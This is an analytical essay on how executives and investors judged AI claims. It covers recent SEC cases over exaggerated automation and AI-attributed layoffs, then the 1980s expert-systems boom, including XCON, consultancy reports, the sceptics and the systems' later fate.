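Presto reported a very high rate of orders completed "without human intervention", which, according to the SEC's order, meant without intervention by restaurant staff. Workers elsewhere, mostly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of the orders. According to Cooley PubCo (2025), people entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version in the second half of 2023. A restaurant owner could not have learned this by watching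 a customer order from the machine. Presto paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary.

An executive's public claims about AI can differ widely from what he privately knows. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* alleges that Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors the app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement, while knowing that contract workers entered many of the orders by hand. In a parallel criminal case, the Justice Department alleges that he restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret. If so, most of Nate's staff could not have corrected an investor's belief about the app.

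An executive can make a false claim without lying. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleged only negligence. GenesisAI, which planned a marketplace for AI models, had projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. The SEC said the company's founder should have known that the projections had no reasonable basis, but he may have believed them. The company and its founder settled without admitting the allegations.

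Fortune (2026) counted 51 AI-related class actions by shareholders in five years, most alleging exaggerated capabilities. That is few compared with the number of companies that talk about AI. Courts can punish a false statement about what a product does today, but it is much harder to prove that an executive didn't believe a forecast.

### Job cuts attributed to AI

Layoffs caused by falling sales are bad news for investors, but they may look like progress if the company says that AI can now do the work. The Daily Upside reports a Resume.org survey in which 59% of 1,000 American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because "it plays better with stakeholders than citing financial constraints". AI may still have played a real part in some of these decisions, so the survey doesn't show that 59% of such explanations were false. But the research firm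 Forrester estimated that AI and automation eliminated fewer than 100,000 American jobs in 2025, far fewer than the headlines suggested.

Some cuts are sincere but premature. In the Return on AI Institute's survey, large cuts made in anticipation of AI far outnumbered those that followed its use. The survey depends on executives' own accounts of their motives, which may be no more reliable there than on an earnings call. But if anything, an executive who wanted to look competent would claim that the gains had come first, so the small number who did so is informative.

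Measured gains don't have to lead to fewer jobs either. Particle's *CEOs Plan to Boost 2026 AI Spend Despite Weak Returns, Surveys Show* cites an American survey by the consultancy EY in which 96% of companies using AI reported productivity gains and 17% said these had led to a smaller workforce. IBM's chief executive said that an AI agent had taken over the work of a few hundred personnel staff, but Emerging Europe notes that IBM's total employment rose because the company spent the savings on programmers and salespeople. A headline that mentioned only the personnel staff would have been accurate but misleading about AI's effect on employment at IBM.

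In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. It kept the assistant, which continued to handle most enquiries. In 2024 Klarna had counted the conversations the assistant handled, but that count did not indicate how satisfied customers with difficult problems would be.

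### Spending more while most projects disappoint

In December 2025 the advisory firm Teneo published *Scaling AI for Success*, a survey that seemed to show chief executives ignoring their own results. Of those surveyed, 68% planned to increase AI spending in 2026, although fewer than half of their current projects had produced a positive return. The share with a tangible return was 40% for administrative projects, 44% for internal ones and 39% for customer-facing ones.

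In October and November 2025, Teneo's own staff surveyed 400 professional investors and more than 350 chief executives of listed companies worldwide with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The survey therefore did not cover chief executives of small firms. Teneo's published method omits how it found respondents and how many declined. TechSpot called the chief executives "executive clients", which Teneo's description does not confirm. If many of them were clients, they may have been more interested in AI than other chief executives.

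Raising spending after such results can be sensible. Suppose a company runs ten AI projects that cost $1 million each, and four succeed. If each success brings in $4 million, the company gets back $16 million for its $10 million, and should probably run more projects. If each brings in only $2 million, the company loses $2 million. The success rate is 40% in both cases, so the survey results don't show whether the investment was good. Some projects that had not yet paid off may also have been only a few months old.

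Among the investors, 53% expected new AI projects to show a positive return within six months. So did 52% of chief executives at companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, but only 16% at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more. A chief executive who privately expects to wait two years has to either disappoint investors who expect a return within six months or find something encouraging to tell them in the meantime.

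### When talk leads to change

Public statements can also commit a company to act. In March 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in a memo that managers must show that AI could not do a job before hiring a person for it. A rule like that changes who gets hired, whatever Lütke privately believed about AI.

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) found that concrete, repeated statements about AI do predict changes at the companies that make them. Rice and Guerrini searched the earnings calls of 13,331 listed companies around the world for evidence that a company was deploying or investing in AI, excluding general enthusiasm. A company counted as an adopter once it gave such evidence in two consecutive quarters. They then compared 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not met this standard. After ChatGPT's release, employment grew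 about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters, a difference of about 70 people a year at a company with 10,000 staff. They also found weaker evidence that adopters' revenue per employee had begun to rise.

This is consistent with Li's result, because a company can use AI to slow its general hiring without employing more AI specialists. But AI may not have caused the slowdown. A company already planning to shrink may have adopted AI, and talked about it, as part of the same plan.

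The same study offers some support for spending before returns arrive. Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue grew about 1.5 points a year more slowly than that of similar companies, while employment did not clearly change. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as the first part of a J-curve, in which a company pays for data, software and training before it benefits from them. At that stage, a board cannot distinguish this pattern from an investment that will never pay off.

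### Confidential answers and public ones

Executives have many reasons to sound confident in public, so it matters who will see their survey answers. An interview in a business magazine reaches investors, staff and rivals under the executive's own name. Executives who answered the Firm Data on AI survey, which central banks helped to run, had no such audience, and most of them reported no effect from AI so far. On earnings calls, by contrast, 95% of the sentences about AI and productivity described productivity as increasing.

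Selection explains part of this gap, because an executive whose company has gained nothing from AI can leave it out of an earnings call but has to answer a survey question about it. Executives also talk mostly about the future on these calls, and they might give a central bank hopeful forecasts too. A fair test would compare what the same executives said in public and in confidence about the same period. Without such a test, asking about last year's output or employment is a better guide than asking whether AI will transform the business.

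Confidentiality removes the audience, but it can't correct an executive's own mistakes, such as the overprecision in finance executives' stock market forecasts.

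## How companies came to believe in expert systems, 1980 to 1987

Executives in the 1980s also learned about AI mostly from what other companies said, and for several years much of what they heard was about one program, XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest American computer makers, put XCON into regular use in January 1980 to check and complete customers' orders. The program worked and apparently saved Digital a lot of money, but other companies drew conclusions from it that Digital's experience only partly supported.

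### XCON's first two years

Most computer makers sold a few standard systems, but Digital let customers choose the parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes how he and others at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, which they called R1, to handle these orders. A typical order for Digital's VAX-11/780 computer contained about 90 components from a list of roughly 420. The parts had to fit into the right cabinets with enough slots, power and cable. About one order in five lacked something the computer needed. Technical editors worked through the orders by hand, and Digital had tried and failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs.

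In December 1978 McDermott and a colleague offered to try rules instead. The manager responsible wanted to believe them but wouldn't pay, so they built a prototype first. It had about 250 rules and took three months of one person's time. One rule applied when the program was placing a certain kind of circuit board. If a box had enough free slots of the right type, the program then checked whether there was panel space for the board's connections.

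In April 1979, about 60 people at Digital watched a demonstration of the program. It could handle simple orders, but nobody was convinced that it could learn to handle complex ones. Digital paid for five more months of work, with a target of 75% of orders configured correctly. This was a sensible response to a demonstration, because Digital was paying for a harder test rather than a finished product. McDermott met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. By then the program had three times as many rules as the prototype, which he had guessed contained half the knowledge it needed.

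Digital next gave the program its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and 10 of them involved details that human configurers didn't normally work out. The experts were extremely impressed, and people at Digital expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right before long.

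It did much worse than that in its first year. From May to December 1980, the staff who supervised it filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups, and in two of these the program was not at fault: someone had typed in the order wrongly, or the person reporting had misunderstood the output. If each report described one problem, XCON's rules or its list of components were to blame in about

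40% × 3/5 = 24%

of orders. The 50-order test had found 12 mistakes, which is also 24 per hundred orders. The match is partly a coincidence, since orders became more complex in 1980. But it suggests that the test had measured the program's reliability quite well, and that people had expected too much from correcting the 12 mistakes. As McDermott explains, the program had met only a tiny fraction of the orders customers might place, so new orders kept exposing new gaps.

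XCON also added any parts missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the factory didn't want this. When an order was incomplete, the staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a plan that included parts nobody had ordered. The builders had not found out that the factory worked this way. Changing the program took less than a month of one person's work.

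An executive who judged XCON by its 1980 record might have dropped it, but Digital kept it and used problem reports to correct it. By 1986, XCON had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98%.

### What it cost to keep XCON correct

XCON's accuracy depended on people adding and changing rules. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) lists 480 rules about configuration and another 292 that held the general knowledge the program needed to use them. Accounts of XCON's growth often start from the 480 alone. The total then fell because a rewrite removed duplicates, and later rose again.

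| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979, prototype | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, original version | 772, including 480 about configuration |
| June 1980, rewritten version | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| 1989 | 10,000 |

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing its successor in a new language meant to make changes easier.

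The work needed specialists. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a researcher at Digital, describes how the company took over the program and calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. The first maintenance group was mostly Digital engineers who were not AI experts, and none of them knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train more people.

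In 1980 Digital planned a group of 12. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM, which cites the Digital team's history, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989).

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year. The usual explanation was that Digital gave away fewer parts to make up for mistakes, assembled computers faster and had more satisfied customers. Digital itself claimed savings of more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. The related system was probably XSEL, which helped salespeople choose components with the customer before passing the order to XCON. The two figures are compatible, but someone who read both and missed the second system would think that XCON's savings had risen by more than half.

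Both are also estimates of what would have happened without the program. Digital could count the free parts it shipped, but it had to guess how many more it would have shipped and how many customers it would have lost if technical editors had handled the growing number of orders.

Even with 59 people to pay, the investment was probably a good one for Digital. If each person cost $100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $5.9 million, far less than the $40 million in savings. But a company with the same range of products and a tenth as many orders might save only $4 million. Its upkeep would cost nearly as much as Digital's, because the number of rule changes depends mainly on how often the products change, not on how many are sold. Even if its program worked as well as XCON, the company would lose almost $2 million a year.

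### How one success became the standard proof

Time reported that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use that companies could use to judge the technology. It remained the usual example long afterward. Communications of the ACM notes that almost every textbook and magazine discussion of expert systems explained how XCON had shortened VAX deliveries by months. Reading several of these accounts gave an executive evidence from only one case.

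Digital was the best-known satisfied user of expert systems, but it was an unusual company to learn from because it also had a commercial interest in AI. It had been the main supplier of computers to AI researchers during the 1970s, and Polit writes that people inside and outside the company saw it as a natural supplier of machines and tools for AI. Polit found it somewhat ironic that XCON gave Digital the image of a leader in AI, since the project had not at first been a large commitment.

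The people who worked with the program were slower to believe in it than its fame suggests. McDermott expected each success to end the caution at Digital, but each time only a few people changed their minds. Around the start of 1981, after a year of regular use, confidence in the approach began to spread quickly within the company. People outside Digital mostly heard about the savings, not the year of problem reports.

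The task suited the method unusually well. Two manuals already listed many of the constraints, and a Digital engineer had broken the job into smaller steps before McDermott arrived. At almost every step the program had enough information to determine a correct next move, so it rarely had to undo a step. A technician could see whether the parts fitted, so mistakes showed up within days or weeks. A bank using an expert system to approve loans would wait years to learn which approvals had been wrong, and would never learn what happened to most of the applicants it turned down.

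The program's success also depended partly on luck. McDermott and his colleague almost started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which were the bigger and more serious problem because they had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He thought that Digital would then likely never have adopted the program. What became the standard proof that expert systems worked would have been another failed attempt to automate the job, for reasons that had little to do with how useful expert systems were elsewhere.

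### Fear of Japan

XCON gave companies a reason to think that expert systems could work, and an announcement from Japan made investing in them seem urgent. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, the Japanese announced a plan to develop a "fifth generation" of computers, in which expert systems would play an important part. In 1987 the British consultancy Butler Cox described this announcement as the real impetus for substantial investment in expert systems. Several billion dollars had since gone into research, experiments and working systems in Europe alone. Britain had started the Alvey programme, the European Community had started Esprit, and eleven American computer suppliers were paying for a joint research company.

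Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had led the development of some of the first expert systems, did much to spread the alarm in the United States. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about the Japanese project. He warned that without massive public investment Japan would overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and he called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Communications of the ACM describes his campaign as hugely successful. Feigenbaum also co-founded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain if others believed what he said, though he may well have founded the companies because he believed it himself.

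American executives in 1983 had good reason to take the comparison with televisions and motorcycles seriously, because Japanese companies had recently taken over markets that American companies had thought secure. The Japanese, however, had announced only research. Their decision to fund it showed that they thought expert systems were promising, which would have been useful evidence if they had reached that view independently. But D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins point out in *Expert systems in UK business* that the Japanese openly acknowledged Western research as a major source of their plans. Western companies that invested because Japan had invested were therefore relying partly on the opinions of Western researchers.

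D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, two British consultants, also write that after the announcement, scientists who had worked in what others considered a backwater were suddenly "feted and funded". By their account, these scientists told business audiences about machines that would learn and reason, and did not always distinguish what they could already build from what they hoped to build. Journalists sometimes confused the two as well. A manager might then hear a talk about learning machines and budget for an expert system that could not learn.

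### Feigenbaum's case for expert systems

The business argument for expert systems was better than the argument from fear of Japanese competition. Feigenbaum, McCorduck and H. Penny Nii collected evidence for it in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), a book about companies that used expert systems.

The argument for expert systems began with the finding that programs performed much better when they contained a lot of knowledge about one subject than when they relied on the general methods of reasoning that early AI researchers had looked for. Feigenbaum argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. Expertise is scarce, slow to acquire, and lost to the company when the expert leaves, so a program that captured even part of it could be very valuable. The company could also copy the program to every branch at little extra cost.

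Suppose two specialists at an insurer handle 2,000 difficult claims a year, and each of their decisions is worth $100 more to the company than an ordinary clerk's. Their skill adds $200,000 a year. Another 48,000 difficult claims go to ordinary clerks because the specialists have no time. If an expert system makes the clerks only half as good as the specialists, it adds

48,000 × $50 = $2.4 million

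a year. A program clearly worse than the experts could therefore be worth twelve times as much as the experts themselves. This also answers the objection that expert systems were not really intelligent, because the insurer doesn't need them to be.

Several systems fitted this pattern. British Telecom had one for repairing the circuit boards in its office telephones, a job apprentices did under the supervision of experts. It took less than ten days of one expert's time and 14 weeks of work by a knowledge engineer who had never built an expert system. It had 270 rules and ran on an ordinary personal computer. Three repair centres were using it when d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described it, and at one of them an engineer who was not an expert could repair the boards without help. It also found faults that nobody had explicitly entered. At British Gas, a system that started as a demonstration cut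 the time an expert needed to predict corrosion in a gas well from half a day to a few minutes.

A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1988) wrote that the book left little doubt that advances such as AI were dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked, including American Express. This claim covered only some corporations, and the book's cases can't show how many companies succeeded, because they were presented as successes under the subtitle "How Visionary Companies Are Using Computers to Make Huge Profits".

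The argument is also little help in deciding how large a system to build. The research firm Ovum recalled that Feigenbaum and his followers had urged companies to "go-for-broke", arguing that expert systems had to be big and ambitious to be worthwhile. The British Telecom system is evidence against that claim. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that starting with a large project seemed to increase the risk of failure, mainly because of how people reacted to it rather than faults in the program.

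### Butler Cox in 1983 and 1987

Butler Cox sold research to large organisations that subscribed to its foundation. Its two reports on expert systems show how the advice to executives changed. Charles Chang, one of its consultants, worked on both.

Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983) listed 41 systems and found that only one, XCON, had made a genuine commercial impact. Many of the others were university research that nobody had built to make money, so the count doesn't show how often corporate projects failed. According to the report, each system covered a small, specialised subject, took years to build and could cost a million dollars or more. The field still needed better methods of acquiring knowledge, handling uncertainty and training staff, and of the improvements the report listed, it described only cheaper hardware as certain. It concluded that expert systems would not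 revolutionise data processing in the next five years, and advised most companies to limit themselves to small experiments, mainly to learn from them.

Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (October 1987) praised its predecessor for having been right, although the five years still had eleven months to run. Its own advice was very different. Expert systems were ready to exploit, and companies had a "limited window of opportunity" to gain an advantage over competitors, meaning a period when a technology is reliable enough to be worth the risk but not yet so common that everyone has it. The report said the window had already opened for several industries.

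Some of the change was justified. In 1983 the software cost tens of thousands of dollars and needed special computers that cost about as much again. By 1987 a company could buy a shell for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and run it on a personal computer. The consultants interviewed 58 organisations and 24 suppliers, and examined or heard about more than 200 practical applications. Many of the users were clerks or administrators, which is consistent with Feigenbaum's argument.

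The foundation also received answers from 104 of its members.

| Position in 1987 | Share of the 104 members |
|---|---|
| Had an expert system in operation | 13% |
| Had one at the pilot, experimental or development stage | 62% |
| Were considering one | 15% |
| Had done nothing | 10% |

In this table, nine in ten members were at least considering expert systems, which would alarm anyone in the remaining tenth. But only about one in six of the companies that had started work had a system in operation. The 62% showed that many companies thought the technology worth trying, but the trials had not finished, so the figure could not show whether the technology was worth having. Members interested in expert systems were also probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about them.

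The suppliers' figures were more impressive but less reliable. Butler Cox wrote to 80 suppliers in Europe, and the 20 that replied claimed that customers were using their products in 4,400 applications. Two of the suppliers accounted for 3,500 of these. The consultants acknowledged the problem but pointed out that the other suppliers still had 900. They added that the applications were not trivial, since nearly a third contained at least 5,000 rules "or the equivalent".

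That last claim is hard to believe. Even if it refers only to the 900, nearly 300 systems would have been close to XCON in size. XCON had 6,200 rules at the time, after seven years of work by a specialised group. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who visited some of the most experienced companies in Britain, found that a typical application took one person between three months and two years. The phrase "or the equivalent" may explain part of the difference. British Coal's system for predicting dangerous releases of methane, for instance, had 6,000 lines but only about 700 rules, so a supplier who counted lines would have put it in the largest group.

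Butler Cox warned readers that much of the published information came from organisations with something to gain, and that many so-called consultants had hardware or software to sell. It acknowledged that only a few expert systems had yet brought substantial business benefits. It also reported that New Scientist had announced in December 1986 that the bubble was bursting, and that the head of the Alvey programme had lowered his forecast. Yet it had "no doubt" that expert systems were ready for serious use. Butler Cox was a consultancy too, and a minority of its foundation's members supplied information technology, but its report four years earlier had been cautious, so these interests didn't always make it enthusiastic.

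The market forecasts it quoted should have made readers cautious. Research firms expected European spending on expert system products to grow five- to tenfold by 1992, but they disagreed about how much companies were already spending. Their estimates for 1986 ranged from $80 million to $160 million in Europe and from $400 million to $1 billion in the United States.

The two reports differed most in the kind of belief they encouraged. In 1983 the question was whether expert systems could do useful work at an acceptable cost. By 1987 Butler Cox thought they could, and much of its argument for acting immediately was about competitors. The 1987 report had evidence that expert systems worked in many places, but very little evidence that companies that started early kept an advantage.

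### The doubters

Executives could also find less enthusiastic opinions. *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), from INPUT, another research firm, said that most of the excitement came from the media, not users. It found few practical applications and excessive maintenance, and warned that expert systems "may not work, and you may not know it". Ten years before Gartner drew its hype cycle, it also repeated an observation that it traced to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that people first overrate a new technology and later undervalue it. INPUT's advice was good, but its evidence was no stronger than the enthusiasts'. The firm had read about the subject, talked to knowledgeable people and, in its own words, reached its conclusions "intuitively".

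Some of the sharpest doubts came from AI researchers. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at their 1984 national conference about whether the field was heading for trouble. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) described a worst case in which the American military's AI programme collapsed, Japan's project and every start-up failed, and large companies lost interest. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought it was unlikely but worth taking steps to prevent.

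Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the audience about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies. The developer had a doctorate in biology and thought that an expert system contained everything a person knew and was therefore just like that person. Schank told him nobody could do that yet. The developer replied that this was what expert systems were. A belief like this is hard to correct with news about the technology, because the person holding it has made the capability part of the definition.

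Schank worried about big business and had little interest in what the public thought. Companies such as Xerox, Texas Instruments and Exxon were setting up AI groups, and there weren't nearly enough trained people to staff them. In many cases, he said, the members had read a book about AI. He expected such groups to produce less than their companies hoped. The companies' presidents would then complain about AI itself to senior people in government, even if the technology was sound and only needed more time.

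John McDermott, who had built XCON, was on the same panel and disagreed. He said the people he met who might pay for expert systems had "an extremely healthy caution", and he often had to suggest more ambitious uses than they had in mind. He accepted that many attempts would fail and that some managers underestimated the training required. But he thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed, as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved helpful.

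Both men had experience to support their views. McDermott had seen Digital stay with a program that fell short of expectations in its first year. But Digital had a costly bottleneck, a maintenance group and a program that improved each month, so it had more reason to persist than the companies Schank was thinking of, which had started AI groups because others had them. An audience member from one of the fifty largest American companies partly supported McDermott, saying that his company's four AI staff were looking for small improvements and had already begun to avoid the term "AI". Another said that companies sending staff to a one-day tutorial did have high expectations.

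Someone else in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history", and said he couldn't see any. McDermott named several, including one that advised on oil drilling, but admitted he didn't know how much the companies used them or how much money they saved. He did know of a few newer systems in use at Digital. Four years after XCON entered service, McDermott, who perhaps had the best view of the field, could vouch for other successes mainly at Digital.

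D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found similar uncertainty among British companies a few years later. Their survey, an update of one from 1984, chose companies likely to have useful experience, so the results probably made British business look more advanced than it was. Most large organisations now had a team working on expert systems. The most experienced had 8 to 12 applications in operation, but apart from suppliers these were only a few giant corporations. A slightly larger group had two to five. Some famous names in the field had not yet delivered any system for business use.

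Senior managers got contradictory advice from their own capable middle managers. Some called expert systems an expensive dream, some a new method of programming, and others a revolution that borrowed from human abilities. Butler Cox also found sceptics and naive believers, often in the same organisation. The companies' experience best fitted the view that expert systems were a new method of programming. The systems were useful in very narrow areas and had no cleverness of their own, while people imagined uniquely clever programs with a wide scope.

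This misconception could discourage companies as well as excite them. One consultant said that his clients' managers were "just beginning to get over their fright at expert systems". Many feared high costs, although most British business applications ran on cheap personal computer software. Managers who expected a revolution had good reason to wait, because businesses don't usually welcome revolutions. They might have bought an expert system if the seller had described it as a modest program to help apprentices repair telephones.

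Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to learn what companies were doing with expert systems. The closer a project came to giving a company an advantage, the less its staff could say about it, so outsiders heard about the simplest systems from the companies and the grandest ones from the press. Secrecy also made it easy for managers to believe they were ahead of everyone else in their industry. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins called the secrecy a self-imposed wound. But they thought almost every company had many tasks simple enough for a cheap expert system, and they expected the number in operation to rise sharply within a year.

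Even a simple count of working systems was unreliable. In *Expert systems—the second wave*, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988) of Ovum reported that operational expert systems had still been rare in mid-1987 in banking and other financial services, a sector that usually adopted new technology early. Those "quoted as operational" often turned out to be still on trial. Butler Cox had done its research in the first half of that year. If some of its members also counted trial systems as operational, fewer than 13% had a system in real use.

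Such answers may have been honest. A team might call its system operational because three enthusiasts used it every morning, even if the branch managers had never heard of it. An executive could have settled the matter by asking how many people outside the project had used the system in the past week, and what they would do if someone switched it off.

Ovum sold market research on expert systems and remained optimistic about them, but it had gone back to check and found real progress. In the second quarter of 1988 it contacted 29 banks at the forefront of the technology and found systems operating at 19. Of the 12 banks it studied more closely, at least seven had started using their systems within the past year. One, Security Pacific in California, reported that a system for detecting bank card fraud had saved $144,000 in potential losses in one weekend. Claims that had often been premature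 in 1987 were starting to come true at the leading banks, just as many of the companies that sold the technology were running into losses.

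## What became of corporate expert systems after 1987

By 1988 the companies that used expert systems were faring very differently from the companies that sold them. When people say that expert systems failed, they may mean that companies stopped using the programs, suppliers went out of business, the name went out of fashion, or programmers gave up writing rules. These things happened at different times and largely for different reasons, though programmers never entirely gave up writing rules.

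### The systems in a 1987 catalogue

The best evidence about the programs themselves comes from Grandon Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995). Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important subset by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them. If the losses came at a steady rate, companies gave up about one system in five each year, since 0.8^5 is about 33%.

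Gill's analysis suggests that many systems had short lives mainly for managerial reasons, not because of poor technical performance or missed financial targets. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

A system that lasted only a few years could still have been a good investment. Suppose the insurer with 60 claims clerks pays $200,000 for an expert system that saves $150,000 a year, and drops it after three years because its developer has left. The insurer is $250,000 better off, but a survey like Gill's would count the system as abandoned. Dropping the system was still a mistake, because the insurer could have paid for a replacement developer and kept saving $150,000 a year.

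In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) describe eight expert systems they had helped to develop at Nokia, the Finnish telecoms company, between 1986 and 1990. One, DXCON, worked out which equipment to put in a telephone exchange. It was slow, and some operations took half an hour, but staff used it for several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it around 1997 because fixed telephone exchanges had become a less important business.

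A program for planning projects could schedule tasks automatically, but users mostly preferred to move them around by hand. A program for designing cables did worse and never got beyond limited, mostly experimental use, because its rules did not cover enough kinds of cable and it had no graphical screen on which a designer could correct its suggestions.

Users may also reject a system because of what it does to their jobs. In *Expert Systems Usage*, Gill (1996) examined systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that long-term use was related to how each system had changed its users' work. The theory behind the study predicts that people will keep using a system that gives them more control over a task or makes the task less routine. A claims clerk might keep using a program that lets her settle difficult claims without asking a specialist. If the program makes the decisions and she only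 types in the facts, she has a reason to avoid it even when its decisions are good.

The loss of developers did so much damage partly because many systems depended on one person. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by a single developer. The study found that systems did better when they dealt with an important problem and had a capable developer, but found no clear effect of support from managers. Gill's claim that the causes were managerial therefore doesn't imply that enthusiastic executives could have saved the systems.

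The line between managerial and technical causes is also less clear than Gill's result suggests. Nokia's engineers tried to collect experienced designers' rules for radio circuits so that less experienced staff could use them. They built a prototype fairly easily but then found it very hard to keep the rules up to date. A company that can't find anyone to maintain a large set of interacting rules has a staffing problem caused by how the program works. An expert system could meet every technical target when it entered service and still need more skilled maintenance than the company would keep providing.

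### Which systems got into the catalogue

Gill's sample came from publicised systems, which could have biased the survival rate in either direction. Companies are more likely to publicise systems that work, and researchers can more easily trace systems still in use. Both effects would make the true survival rate lower than a third. But Gill also notes that many well-publicised applications turned out to be pure hype, and these would have disappeared quickly. A modest program that helped apprentices repair telephones might have lasted longer without appearing in a catalogue.

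Some of the most valuable expert systems may be missing from public accounts because companies kept them secret. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst recalls a small conference in 1984 where a speaker from United Airlines said the company was gaining more than $100 million a year from a flight pricing system it had built itself. The analyst assumed the speaker had misspoken, but others in the room took the figure seriously. United didn't let anyone discuss the system in public again for a long time.

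Gill's explanations depend on what people said over the telephone, sometimes years after the events. A developer may prefer to blame the users or a change of priorities, and a manager may prefer to blame the developer for leaving. The survival rate is less affected, because it is easier to say whether anyone still uses a program than why they stopped. The Nokia study is also biased, because its authors wrote about their own work and chose the most influential and widely used systems.

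### How the forecasts did

While companies were deciding whether to keep their expert systems, analysts were forecasting how many more they would buy. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), an issue of a newsletter for managers edited by the analyst Paul Harmon, compares his projections for American sales of expert system tools in 1989 with his estimates of actual sales. Mid-sized tools ran on personal computers and workstations and mostly cost $5,000 to $8,000. Mainframe tools ran on a company's large central computers. AI researchers favoured the programming language Lisp.

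| Tools | Units projected for 1989 | Estimated units sold | Revenue projected | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 7,000 | 4,500 | not given | $23.5 million or $30 million |
| Mainframe | 400 | 237 | $25 million | $22 million |
| Written in Lisp | 1,100 | 970 | $23 million | $22.5 million |
| For one type of problem | 200 | more than 200 | $6 million | about $6 million |

The two conflicting revenue figures for mid-sized tools come from the same newsletter, one from its text and the other from a table. Harmon, who called his method "less than scientific", asked vendors for their sales, talked to users, and adjusted the numbers until they were roughly consistent. Vendors were less willing to help than in earlier years, partly because several had done worse than they expected.

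Much of the error in the forecast for mid-sized tools came from not knowing what had already happened. Harmon had thought that vendors sold 4,500 of these tools in 1988, so 7,000 meant growth of 56%. He later learned that some of the 4,500 were European sales and that the American figure was about 3,500. Growth of 56% from there would have given

3,500 × 7,000 / 4,500 ≈ 5,400

sales in 1989. The wrong starting point therefore accounts for about 1,600 of the 2,500 missing sales, and excessive optimism about growth for the other 900.

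The forecast of mainframe revenue was good partly by luck. Harmon had expected 400 sales at an average of $62,500. Vendors made only 237 sales, but the average was about $93,000, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. According to the newsletter, unit sales fell short because companies that had chosen a mainframe tool bought one or two copies and then many cheap versions for personal computers, on which their programmers could learn. Harmon expected the mainframe purchases to follow and predicted 400 again for 1990.

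He also scored the newsletter's eleven general predictions for 1989, and gave himself eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. He counted as right his prediction that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear" that year. But he had also projected sales of 1,100 Lisp tools, and he estimated that vendors sold 970, more than the year before. (The increase may be due to four products he had added to the category.) Forecasters who grade their own vague predictions can score well even when their numerical forecasts are off by 40%.

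Harmon's forecast for 1990 was that "the AI winter is over" and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. But at a 2018 meeting of expert systems pioneers, he said that the idea of every company running several expert systems had not worked out and that the business model had been wrong from the start.

### The $4 billion market

Larger forecasts from the middle of the decade were much less accurate. Gill mentions a predicted $4 billion market that proved smaller "by an order of magnitude", or roughly $400 million. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 projection that the AI industry would grow from $719 million that year to $4,245 million in 1990. This projection was probably the source of Gill's $4 billion figure or very similar to it.

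Only $810 million of the 1990 total was for expert systems. The largest item was AI computers, at $1,570 million, and much of the rest was for programs that recognised images or handled ordinary language. An executive who heard "$4 billion" in a talk about expert systems could easily have thought the market for them would be five times as large as forecast.

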